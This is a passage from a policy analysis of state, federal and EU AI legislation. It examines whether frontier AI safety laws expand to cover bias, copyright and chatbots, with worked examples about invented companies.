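| SB 2 (2025), passed by the Senate | Notices, corrections and appeals | None | None |
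| SB 5 (2026), enacted | Notices about hiring software | None | Whistleblower protection |

Connecticut's 2024 draft (Connecticut General Assembly, 2024) covered more of the relevant subjects in one section than any other American text discussed here. It would have required developers of generative AI to use reasonable care to prevent unlawful disparate impact, unfair trade practices, invasions of privacy and violations of intellectual property rights. Developers of general-purpose models would also have had to reduce those risks, check their training data for bias, and achieve appropriate levels of safety, cybersecurity and "corrigibility," meaning how easily people can correct a system or shut it down.

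The drafters of this section extended a consumer law to the models themselves, rather than starting with bioweapons and then adding copyright. The section had no minimum for computing power, and its list of risks began with harms to consumers. A critic could still fairly cite it as proof that legislators see bias, copyright and model safety as parts of one problem.

The 2025 bill had a narrower purpose. As introduced, it was meant to protect consumers from "algorithmic discrimination and unfair treatment," according to FastDemocracy's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The committee's version, summarized in the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 2* (2025), would have regulated general-purpose models, but mainly so that businesses using them could complete their impact assessments. It would also have required developers to notify the attorney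 general within 90 days of learning that their high-risk system had probably discriminated against at least 1,000 people. California's incident reports, by contrast, concern events such as a theft of model weights that results in death.

Maroney cut most of these duties in May 2025. Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill* reported that he removed two key sections on discrimination within hours of the Senate vote to try to win over Republicans, the House and the governor. He also cut the duties on general-purpose models. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 2* (May 15, 2025) describes the version the Senate passed, which still required businesses to tell people when software helped make an important decision about them, and to let them correct wrong data and appeal.

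That version added a provision for an "AI safety institute," but it only asked a contractor to plan one. The institute would set standards for applying AI safely and offer businesses tools such as test data and bias evaluation kits. Its work did not include catastrophic risk, though a keyword search would probably count the institute as a frontier safety provision.

Catastrophic risk was therefore a late addition to Maroney's program. Neither official summary of the 2025 bill lists any provision on it, and the frontier section in SB 5 uses terms from the law California enacted between the two sessions. Over the same period, the rules on discrimination shrank from a duty of care covering housing, lending, health care and other fields to notices about hiring and other employment decisions. SB 5 also makes clear that using software in these decisions is no defense against a discrimination claim.

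### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product-safety law that would also protect fundamental rights. The proposal banned a few uses of AI and set requirements for high-risk systems, including software for hiring, education and credit. It contained no duties for general-purpose models.

In December 2022, less than a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, national governments in the Council of the EU agreed a position that would have applied some of the AI Act's high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. The European Parliament went further in June 2023. Its text would have required developers of foundation models to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and developers of generative models to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had used in training.

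France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules of this kind during the final negotiations. The December 2023 compromise kept binding duties for all general-purpose models but reserved the heaviest for those with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models of any size. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rights holders' opt-outs from data mining, and must publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

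If Pebble, the invented maker of a homework helper, trained its own general-purpose model with 5 × 10^24 operations and offered it in Europe, it would need the copyright policy and the training summary but would normally have no duties under Article 55. Halden's model, at 3 × 10^26 operations, would need both documents and would also be subject to Article 55. Releasing its model as open source would excuse Pebble from some technical documentation, but not from the copyright duties. The copyright provisions address a different harm from the systemic-risk provisions, bind more companies and apply to much smaller models.

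Systemic risk is also broader than catastrophic risk. Its legal definition includes large-scale effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, so it could in principle cover discrimination by a widely used model. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the July 2025 code of practice, whose safety and security chapter names four specific risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Copyright and transparency each have their own chapter.

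Companies could sign some chapters without the others. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's copyright and transparency duties. This suggests that the subjects can still be separated in practice, even though one law covers them all. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to fine providers of these models from August 2026.

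The copyright duties count as accretion under the definitions used here, and the accretion is larger than in any of the American bills. Lawmakers added the duties to protect authors and publishers, but the proposal they amended was about product safety and fundamental rights, not catastrophic risk. Parliament voted for the copyright summary about six months before negotiators agreed on the systemic-risk category, which was also an addition to the original proposal.

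The European history supports a weaker version of the critics' claim. Both additions followed from the decision to regulate general-purpose models directly, rather than only the ways people use them. Once a law covers the companies that train these models, training data becomes an obvious next subject, and publishers and musicians know which companies they want the law to bind. SB 53 covers some of the same companies, but California already had a separate statute on training data when its legislature wrote the bill. The EU was negotiating one large AI law over three years, so anyone in Europe who wanted transparency about training data had a strong reason to seek it in that law.

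### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a draft for comment on June 4, 2026 (Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026)). The bill has four titles and 45 sections after the short title, and 22 of those sections cover workforce and education. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an analysis by a lawyer who works on catastrophic risk, identifies five sections as notable for that subject.

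The main safety duties resemble those in the state laws, and Bullock notes that the drafters copied some from SB 53 almost word for word. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, large frontier developers would have to hire outside auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that would receive $100 million a year. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

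The rest of the draft covers a great deal:

- grants for AI lessons in schools and up to eight "Centers of AI Excellence" at community and technical colleges;
- forecasts of employment in at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI;
- notices that tell workers when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff;
- higher fines for fraud, with heavier penalties where someone used AI;
- a study of whether the government pressures AI companies to restrict speech;
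- a review of liquid cooling for data centers.

The summary lists no copyright section, no duty on algorithmic discrimination and no rules on children's chatbots. The draft's closest consumer provisions concern fraud. The draft is therefore a good example of an omnibus bill but not of safety legislation picking up the subjects that critics mention.

The central bargain was over state law. Bullock writes that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws, and that Trahan agreed in return for federal oversight of frontier developers. The draft would block state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. This is vote trading, but the provision added to the bill limits regulation. Bullock argues that it also created opponents, because courts might read that wording to cover more than the frontier laws of California,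 New York and Illinois. He expects that many critics, including child-safety advocates, would support the bill or stay neutral if it clearly overrode only those laws.

On July 23, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which is narrower than the draft. Trahan was among its original cosponsors. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, described it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger one. It covers only transparency, audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors thus separated the safety duties from the education and labor sections, although Congress has no single-subject rule requiring them to.

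The larger act was still a discussion draft in July. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. One measure described in the article would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI, a description that fits the FRONTIER Act.

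### From omnibus laws to narrow bills

The share of laws that combine catastrophic risk with other subjects can differ from the chance that a narrow bill will widen, because some of those laws may have started as broad bills. Suppose ten states each enact one law with frontier provisions, and three of the laws also regulate hiring software. Three legislatures may have written broad bills from the beginning while seven wrote narrow bills that stayed narrow, in which case no narrow bill gained a hiring rule. The same ten statutes could also result if all ten bills began narrow and three widened, which would put the rate at 30 percent.

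Connecticut's law belongs to the first kind of history. The EU's is harder to place because it did widen, but it already covered bias in hiring and lending at the start. Legislators writing a law with such a broad purpose have little reason to refuse another subject. Maroney, whose bill had dozens of sections, could hardly have told colleagues that social media belonged in a different bill, as Wiener could with discrimination.

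The omnibus cases still weaken one reason to expect narrow bills to stay narrow, which is that state legislators can usually put other AI proposals in other bills. Connecticut had two such bills, SB 86 and HB 5037, that had cleared committee, but legislators merged parts of them into SB 5 when time ran short and the governor's support was at stake. They kept SB 4, a companion bill on privacy and data-driven pricing, separate, and Lamont signed that as well. Having other bills available makes it less necessary to add provisions to a narrow one, but a deadline or a governor with his own proposals can still lead legislators to combine them.

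A narrow bill would be most exposed to the same pressure if its sponsor needed the support of someone whose own AI proposal was waiting for a vote. This could happen to the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors drafted education, workforce and fraud sections that they later left out, and they could offer to restore them to win votes. If they do, the additions would show up in a comparison of the final text with H.R. 9925 as introduced in July, but not with the June draft, which already covered those subjects.

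## Colorado's discrimination law: broad from the start, then narrowed

Colorado's 2024 AI act covered software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. It never dealt with catastrophic risk, so it cannot show whether safety bills pick up other subjects, but it is a useful comparison for the cuts made to those bills. Legislators removed copyright rules from the Colorado bill before passing it, and two years later they replaced the act with a much lighter one before any company had to comply. Since a discrimination law also shrank this much, the cuts to safety bills may have had little to do with their focus on safety.

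### What the 2024 act required

Senator Robert Rodriguez introduced SB 24-205 on April 10, 2024. Governor Polis signed it on May 17 but urged legislators to revise it before its duties were due to begin on February 1, 2026.

As signed, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers and deployers of *high-risk* systems to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in one, meaning that its output helped someone make the decision and could change the result. The label therefore depended on how a business used the system, regardless of how powerful the system was. The act covered the same seven fields as the current law, plus legal services.

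Mesa Loans, an invented online lender with 80 employees, buys a credit-scoring program from Tally, an invented software company. Mesa is not a bank, which matters because the act treated banks as compliant if their regulators already held them to equivalent rules. The act would have worked like this:

1. Tally gives Mesa documentation that summarizes the training data, the program's known limitations and how Tally tested it for discrimination. It also posts a statement on its website about how it manages that risk.
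2. Mesa sets up a risk-management program, for instance one based on the federal government's voluntary AI framework. It writes an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days of any major modification.
3. Mesa tells each applicant about the program before it makes a decision. If it refuses the loan, it explains how the score contributed and what data the program used. The applicant can correct wrong data and appeal, to a human reviewer if that is technically feasible.
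4. In its yearly review, Mesa finds that the program has unlawfully marked down applicants who speak little English. It has 90 days to tell the attorney general. Once Tally receives a credible report of this from Mesa, it has 90 days to tell the attorney general and its other known customers.

This finding would not have proved that Mesa broke the law. If a company had carried out its specific duties, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care, though the attorney general, who alone could enforce the act, could try to rebut that presumption. Violations of Colorado's consumer protection statute carry penalties of up to $20,000 each, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189* (2026), the official estimate of the later bill's costs. If a court had counted 500 rejected applicants as 500 violations, Mesa could have owed up to $10 million.

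With 40 employees, Mesa could have skipped the risk-management program and the impact assessments if it used Tally's program as intended, did not train it on Mesa's own data, and gave applicants Tally's assessment. Mesa would still have owed a duty of care and had to explain refusals.

### A frontier developer with almost no duties

The act had no computing threshold, so Halden, the invented frontier developer, would not have triggered any duty by training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations.

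Halden's chatbot would probably have been exempt too. The act excluded software that answers questions in ordinary language and is subject to a policy against discriminatory or harmful content, unless someone used it as a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Halden's only remaining duty would have been to make sure people knew they were dealing with an AI system, unless this was obvious.

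Halden's position would have been less clear if a lender had gone against its wishes and used the chatbot to rank applicants. The exclusion would no longer have applied, but a developer's duty of care covered only risks from the "intended and contracted uses" of its system.

| | Colorado's 2024 act | Typical frontier law |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Unlawful discrimination, even against one person | One incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
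| Covered parties | Businesses that make or use decision software | Developers of frontier models |
| Trigger | Use in a consequential decision | Training with more than 10^26 operations |
| Main duties | Reasonable care, impact assessments, notices | Safety framework, reports on models and incidents |
| Firms affected | Probably thousands | Probably a few dozen at most |

The last row is a rough estimate based on who each law covers. Many ordinary employers, landlords and lenders use decision software, but few companies can afford a frontier training run, which cost about $70 million by Jack Clark's 2024 figure.

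### Copyright rules that lasted 22 days

The bill Rodriguez introduced would have required more of Halden. The April 10 text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered developers of general-purpose models of any size, except those that released their models as open source. They would have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright compliance policy, and publish a detailed summary of their training content. Another section would have required developers to mark AI-generated images, audio and video in a machine-readable format. These rules resemble parts of the EU AI Act, which the drafters may have drawn on.

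A Senate committee rewrote the bill on April 24. The new text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024), kept the rules on copyright and AI-generated media, but both were gone by May 2. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists L.003 as the only floor amendment that day, so L.003 must have removed them.

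The May 2 version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) still opens with a summary of the bill as introduced, including the copyright policy. Someone who read only the first three pages would wrongly think the copyright rules were still in the bill.

The copyright provision was bundled into Colorado's bill and then removed, which narrowed the bill. The pricing rule in SB 1047 was also bundled in and then removed, but it lasted six months. Colorado's first draft supports the critics in one respect, because it shows that a legislator could see bias, copyright and general-purpose models as parts of one subject. But the Senate removed two of the three before its first vote on the bill.

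Colorado's bill gained duties on discrimination as it moved through the legislature. The introduced version required notices but gave people no right to appeal a decision. The committee added that right, and the signed act also let people correct wrong data. SB 53 also gained new duties on the subject it already covered.

None of the bill's three versions (the introduced bill, the committee's text and the signed act) regulated catastrophic risk. The closest provision, found in the first two, required developers of general-purpose models to document the results of an evaluation. The committee specified that the evaluation should check whether the model complied with the bill itself, which was mainly about discrimination. A keyword search would also find "red teaming," in a defense for companies that discovered and fixed their own violations, and "safety clause," a standard declaration at the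 end of many Colorado bills.

### Delay, lawsuit and replacement

Legislators tried to revise the act but could not agree on how. In a special session in August 2025, they settled for moving the start date to June 30, 2026.

The AI company xAI sued Colorado over the act on April 9, 2026. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the company argued that the act compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that xAI also argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that the law would force it to change its training data and instructions to suit the state's views. By suing, xAI, a frontier developer, evidently showed that it expected the act to apply to it. That is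 plausible for a company whose customers use its models to make decisions about people, but less so for one that only offers a chatbot.

The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. It had never before intervened in a challenge to a state's AI regulations, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It objected under the Equal Protection Clause to the act's requirement that companies prevent unintentional differences in how their products affected groups defined by traits such as race and sex, and to its exemption for some uses of AI meant to increase diversity.

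Three days later, a federal court ordered the attorney general not to start enforcing the act, or any law amending it, until he had finished writing rules and the court had ruled in xAI's case.

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. Rodriguez, who sponsored both acts, told CBS News (2026) that the 2024 act had been "pretty aggressive" and that he may have been "a little bit ahead" of his time. Legislators had been trying to revise the act since 2024, so the lawsuit cannot be the original cause of the replacement, though it probably made it more urgent.

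The lighter law also won more votes. The House passed the 2024 act by 41 votes to 22 and its replacement by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly. The final Senate votes were 28 to 7 for the 2024 act and 34 to 1 for the replacement. In California, by contrast, SB 53 lost votes in the Senate as it gained duties.

### What the replacement dropped and kept

| Provision | 2024 act | 2026 act |
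|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk-management program and yearly impact assessment | Yes, with an exemption for small deployers | No |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | No |
| Notice that a person is dealing with an AI system | Yes, unless obvious | No |
| Documentation from developer to deployer | Yes | Yes, less detailed |
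| Notice before a decision | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of a refusal | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Private lawsuits under the act | No | No |

Under the 2026 act, Mesa also has to keep records for three years. Federal law already requires it to send a notice when it refuses credit, and it can use that notice to comply with Colorado's law if it adds the information the state requires.

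The change loosened the human review requirement in one way and tightened it in another. Mesa could now refuse a review because it would cost too much, which the old wording did not clearly allow. But the Colorado General Assembly also defined a meaningful review as one by a trained reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision and does not simply accept the program's score.

The replacement made a few things stricter. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that it voids contract terms that make one party pay for another's discriminatory use of a decision tool. For example, a term requiring Mesa to pay for Tally's own discrimination would be void. Mondaq adds that the new act dropped conditional exemptions for some federally regulated companies, which brings more businesses under the law.

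Reed Smith reports that some people who testified on the replacement asked for fuller disclosures and a right for individuals to sue, because the attorney general's office had limited resources. They also criticized a provision that, until 2030, generally gives companies 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. Their concern about resources was reasonable, since the Colorado Legislative Council Staff expected the act to pay for 0.4 of a lawyer's position for one year, mainly to write the rules. The legislature kept the 60-day period and did not add a right to sue.

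Davis Wright Tremaine called the result a narrower statute, which is true in ordinary language. By the definitions used here, the legislature mostly weakened the law, because the new act still regulates decisions about people but requires much less of the companies that make those decisions. The legislature also narrowed the law slightly by dropping legal services and the general notice about AI systems. The act still deals with bias to some extent, because it sets out how courts should divide fault between developers and deployers when someone sues under existing discrimination law. But it has no duty to prevent discrimination and does not define "algorithmic discrimination," so a strict reader could say that the legislature removed bias as a subject.

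The legislature also repealed both features that the Justice Department had attacked: the duty of care and the definition that contained the diversity exemption.

### Virginia and Texas

Virginia's HB 2094 was a lighter version of Colorado's 2024 act. It covered only systems that their makers specifically intended to make consequential decisions autonomously, or to be a substantial factor in them. The legislature passed it in early 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it that March. He argued that it would burden startups and that discrimination was already illegal. Newsom had also vetoed California's SB 1047, but he complained that it left out high-risk uses.

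In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione introduced HB 1709 in December 2024 with duties like Colorado's, including reasonable care and impact assessments. After business groups objected, he filed a replacement, HB 149, in March 2025, and Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June. As in Colorado, the legislature mostly cut duties. The new law bans developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and an unequal effect on a protected group is not enough alone to prove that intent. Under HB 149, Mesa could use Tally's program without assessing it for bias, as long as Mesa did not intend to discriminate. The law still covers several subjects, since it also bans AI systems designed to encourage self-harm or to produce child sexual abuse material.

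### Why narrowing may not be special to safety bills

Colorado, Virginia and Texas all rejected or cut back a demanding discrimination law between 2025 and 2026, and Connecticut's sponsor reduced his bill to notices about employment decisions. California and New York made large concessions on their safety bills in roughly the same period. Business opposition, reluctant governors and, by 2026, the federal government affected both kinds of law. The cuts to safety bills are therefore weak evidence that their sponsors were unusually disciplined.

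This suggests another reason nobody added a bias rule to SB 53. Such a rule would have drawn opponents who were already defeating or weakening similar rules elsewhere. A sponsor who needed the governor's signature had little to gain from adding one, even if the sponsor thought a safety bill should cover bias. If this is the main reason, safety bills may broaden when the politics change, for instance after a scandal over biased software.

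General resistance to AI regulation explains less about what sponsors wrote in their first drafts. Colorado's first draft covered discrimination, copyright and AI-generated media. The first working text of SB 53 and the introduced version of the RAISE Act covered none of these, which suggests some restraint by their sponsors. Other sponsors were less restrained. SB 1047 had a pricing rule from the start, and the 2026 bills in four states had child protection provisions from the start.

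The comparison rests on only a few states, and they influenced one another. The discrimination bills shared many definitions, and business groups made similar arguments against them from state to state. Also, not every broad bill shrank or failed in these years. New York's Senate passed S 1169, its algorithmic discrimination bill, in June 2026. If New York enacts a demanding version and the RAISE Act still gains no bias rule, that would be better evidence that legislators treat safety laws differently.

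## Growth through separate laws and later rules

Even if a frontier safety bill stays narrow, legislators can put rules on bias, copyright or chatbots in other statutes, and officials can later expand the safety law through the powers it gives them. Comparing versions of the bill would not show either change. California, New York and Illinois, the three states with frontier safety laws, have all taken up other AI harms in separate bills. Their safety laws are too new for officials to have done much with them.

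### California's other AI bills

| Bill | Subject | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 | Documentation of training data | Enacted in 2024, in force since January 2026 |
| AB 412 | Databases of copyrighted works used in training | Pending in mid-2026 |
| SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Signed in October 2025 |
| SB 7 | Automated decisions about workers | Vetoed in October 2025 |

Senator Wiener wrote none of these bills. AB 2013 and the two digital-replica bills that the actors' union supported became law in 2024, the year Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so California regulated training data and digital replicas before it had a frontier law. The digital-replica laws took effect on January 1, 2025, according to *California is instituting new compliance obligations*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. Legislators introduced the other three bills in the table before Wiener added the main safety duties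 to SB 53 in July 2025.

AB 412 was still pending when Engine reviewed the session in mid-2026. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announces the AI bills Newsom signed on September 30, his last day to act on the year's bills, and describes no copyright rule of this kind. It covers only that day's signings, so it does not show what happened to AB 412.

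Newsom signed SB 243 two weeks after SB 53. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) explains that the operator of a companion chatbot must make clear that the chatbot is not human and have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The operator must remind minors every three hours that they are talking to software. Each year, it must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often it referred users to crisis services. These duties resemble the child-protection half of the combined bills in Utah and elsewhere, but California put them in a separate statute.

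SB 7 would have required employers to give workers written notice when they used automated systems for employment decisions. After the veto, labor groups did not try to reopen SB 53, which several of them had supported. They returned in 2026 with nine AI bills and told Newsom that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven and vetoed two on health care, according to Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. Four of the new laws, SB 947, SB 951, AB 1331 and AB 1883, deal with AI and surveillance at work. Among other things, they stop employers from relying only on AI to discipline or fire someone, and require employers to disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff.

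Two other bills from September 30 are better evidence of whether SB 53 is picking up new provisions. One requires developers of clinical decision tools to take reasonable steps to reduce known or predictable bias. California thus imposed a bias duty on some AI developers a year after enacting SB 53, but did so in a health care statute. The other, AB 1864, requires gene synthesis companies to verify their customers and check what genetic material they send out. It addresses the danger of biological weapons, which SB 53 also covers, so it could reasonably have been part of that law, but Assemblymember Marc Berman carried it as a separate bill.

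Advocates in California can also turn a failed bill into a ballot initiative. Engine reports that backers of a bill on children and chatbots did this after Newsom vetoed it in 2025.

### New York's budget as a vehicle

New York's Senate passed S 1169, an algorithmic discrimination bill, in June 2026. The state numbers Senate bills in order of introduction, so the bill was introduced before the RAISE Act, which was S 6953. S 1169 would require independent audits of high-risk systems, which makes it considerably stricter than Colorado's current law. Another New York bill, nearly identical to California's training-data law, was advancing in mid-2026, according to Engine.

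Senator Gounardes, who sponsored RAISE, also proposed the Safe By Design Act, which covers social media, games and messaging. It restricts contact between adults and children and requires platforms to keep AI companions off by default for minors. Duball and White (2026) reported in *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* that Governor Hochul had announced that the state's budget agreement would include the act.

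This is strong evidence that legislators attach AI provisions to bills that are likely to pass. A state has to adopt a budget, so few bills are better suited to this. But having the budget available also made RAISE less useful for the same purpose. Gounardes knew RAISE better than almost anyone and cared about children's safety online, but he did not need to add a children's provision to RAISE. Its chapter amendment had also been settled in December, and reopening the terms to add such a provision would have put that agreement at risk.

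### Illinois's eight bills

Illinois Senate Democrats announced eight AI bills together in May 2026, and the Senate passed all of them on May 21. The table gives each bill's status at the end of June, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Illinois End of Session Report* (2026), except for SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on July 6.

| Bill | Sponsor | Subject | Senate vote | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
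| SB 315 | Edly-Allen | Catastrophic risk | 52–5 | Law |
| SB 316 | Ellman | Companion chatbots | Unanimous | In House committee |
| SB 317 | Ventura | Customer-service chatbots | 56–1 | In House committee |
| SB 318 | Stadelman | Bots that buy event tickets | Unanimous | Law |
| SB 340 | Murphy | Personal data and profiling | 54–3 | In House committee |
| SB 343 | Guzmán | Software that coordinates rents | 34–21 | House replaced its text |
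| SB 415 | Villa | Biometric systems in schools | Unanimous | In House committee |
| SB 416 | Martwick | AI in schools, including grading | Unanimous | In House committee |

The five bills in committee may still move. As of November 25, lawmakers had three working days left in the year (Crawford, Wheeler and Gorner, 2026, *State Week*).

None of the eight deals with copyright. SB 340 comes closest to the discrimination laws. Schweikert (2026), in *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*, wrote that it would prohibit the sale of personal data to influence decisions such as loan approvals, job screening and insurance rates. It would also let people opt out of some uses of their data.

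Illinois legislators used one bill from the AI package, SB 343, for an unrelated purpose. The Senate had passed it to stop landlords from coordinating rents through shared software. On May 28, a House amendment replaced that text with permission for Cook County and Calumet City to use "quick-take," a fast procedure for acquiring land, and the rental rule did not move forward. The legislators chose the bill with the least support for this. SB 315 had passed the House without amendment on May 27.

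The House also had its own priorities. Illinois House Democrats (2026) credited Representative Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz, who led their AI working group, with guiding three bills through the legislature: SB 315, SB 318 and HB 5511, a separate bill on children's use of social media. HB 4248 proposed a ban on *surveillance pricing*, in which a seller uses someone's personal data to set that person's price. It got further than most of the Senate's package, passing both chambers, but the House never voted on the Senate's changes.

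### Whether frontier laws helped the others pass

The strongest evidence that SB 315 helped the other Illinois bills is the way Democrats presented them. Moore placed SB 315 at the center of the package, and Illinois Senate Democrats called all eight bills, including one on concert tickets, an "AI safety and privacy package." Newsom's office similarly described the workplace and health care laws as part of California's "AI safety framework." Politicians can apply the safety label to subjects that the safety statute itself does not cover. A legislator with a chatbot bill may get a hearing more easily once colleagues have agreed that AI safety is urgent.

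The votes give little sign of this. Of Illinois's 59 senators, five voted against SB 315 and two did not vote, so at least 14 of the 21 who opposed the rent bill must have supported SB 315. The House voted 110 to 0 for the frontier bill, but five of its companion bills did not get out of committee.

Several of the ideas were also older than SB 315's text, which dates from May 2026:

- Illinois General Assembly's *SB3384* shows that a bill with the same title as SB 316 was already in a Senate committee by February 18.
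- The Illinois General Assembly's *Rachel Ventura (D)*, a list of one senator's bills, includes an earlier bill by Villa on students' biometric information that stalled in April 2025.
- SB 340 follows a Minnesota data law from 2025, according to Schweikert.

Even Senator Edly-Allen, who combined catastrophic risk with child protection in SB 3261, put a chatbot proposal in a separate bill. PRIA's *Companion AI Protection Act* lists her as the sponsor of that bill, SB 3262.

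Other states provide a better comparison than Illinois alone. At least a dozen chatbot bills became law in 2026, many more than the number of states with frontier laws. Oregon let individuals sue over violations of its chatbot law. Tennessee's frontier bill failed, but the state passed a law that, according to Engine, makes it a felony to knowingly train AI to do certain things, including provide emotional support. Engine called this the most aggressive line any legislature had drawn. California also adopted other AI laws without a frontier law in 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed 17 other AI bills.

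The other laws can evidently pass without a frontier law. A frontier law could still make them somewhat more likely to pass, but that would be hard to measure, because California, New York and Illinois are large states with Democratic legislatures and would probably have passed more AI laws than most states anyway. Union pressure and reports of teenagers harming themselves also explain the workplace and chatbot bills more directly than the passage of SB 53 does.

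Separating the subjects set back supporters of child protection in Illinois. During the negotiations, Edly-Allen gave up a bill that would have required child-protection plans. The package instead included SB 316, which had different duties, but that bill stalled while the frontier bill, SB 315, became law. In its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 316* (2026), NetChoice told the House committee that the bill's definition of a companion would cover business software and that its private lawsuits would make compliance effectively impossible. Those objections did not threaten SB 315, because the chatbot rules were no longer in it.

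### What officials can change

Dean Ball warned of a different kind of growth, in which a regulator expands a law without legislators amending it. The regulator could bring in bias or copyright only if it had some control over how the law defines the harm it covers. Power to change reporting forms or company thresholds would not be enough.

According to Latham & Watkins, California's Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations to the legislature on the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer," but not on the definition of "catastrophic risk."

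Suppose the department recommended lowering the revenue threshold to $25 million, and the legislature agreed. Halden's hypothetical rival, with revenue of $50 million, would have to publish a safety framework for the first time, covering weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Neither company would have to test its model for racial bias or pay authors.

The Office of Emergency Services runs the system that developers and members of the public use to report critical safety incidents. It has some freedom in how it designs the system, but no design would make a complaint about biased hiring software a critical safety incident.

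New York gives its regulator more discretion. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the Department of Financial Services can write regulations after inviting public comment. The department can also share incident reports and summaries of risk assessments with other government bodies, including the attorney general.

A regulation requiring more detail about how Halden protects its model weights would fit the act. A regulation requiring Halden to check whether its model treats loan applicants fairly would be easy to challenge, because the safety framework concerns catastrophic risk as the statute defines it. The act could more plausibly affect other subjects through the sharing of reports. The attorney general also enforces consumer and civil rights laws, and a report filed under RAISE might give that office a reason to investigate Halden under those laws. This would increase Halden's legal risk,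 but any new case would rest on a law that already applied to the company.

The New York office must also report each year to the governor and legislature. If its staff want to regulate more, as Ball would expect, they can say so in that report, but they would need legislators to agree before they could regulate a new harm.

Illinois also defines catastrophic risk in its statute. Illinois officials will administer ownership filings and fees, as in New York. SB 3312, the earlier bill with the same title as SB 315, would have had a state technology department review definitions and recommend changes, according to the Illinois General Assembly. This advisory role is similar to the one in California.

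In all three states, then, officials have more influence over how developers comply than over what the law is about.

### The record by December 2026

SB 53 has been in force for 11 months. The state's first annual summary of reported incidents is not due until 2027, and it will be anonymized, so it will be hard to judge how the office handles particular companies.

RAISE takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its oversight office had no name yet when Davis Polk described the final law. Illinois's law takes effect the same day, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duties to publish a framework and hire auditors begin a year later. This is probably why Capitol News Illinois gave 2028 as the whole act's starting date.

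The California and New York laws delegate the power to accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal standard, but Davis Polk noted that no such standard existed when New York finished its law.

New York's chapter amendment is the only known amendment to any of these laws since a governor signed them. It added the product facts from California's law but no rule on bias or copyright. Newsom's September 2026 announcement describes many additions to California's AI laws but no change to SB 53.

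Even if none of the three laws has gained a new subject, that is weak evidence that none will. SB 53, the final RAISE Act and SB 315 have existed for about 2.3 years in total, counting from when each was signed. If each law had a 20 percent chance per year of gaining a new subject, there would still be about a 60 percent chance (0.8^2.3) that none had done so by now.

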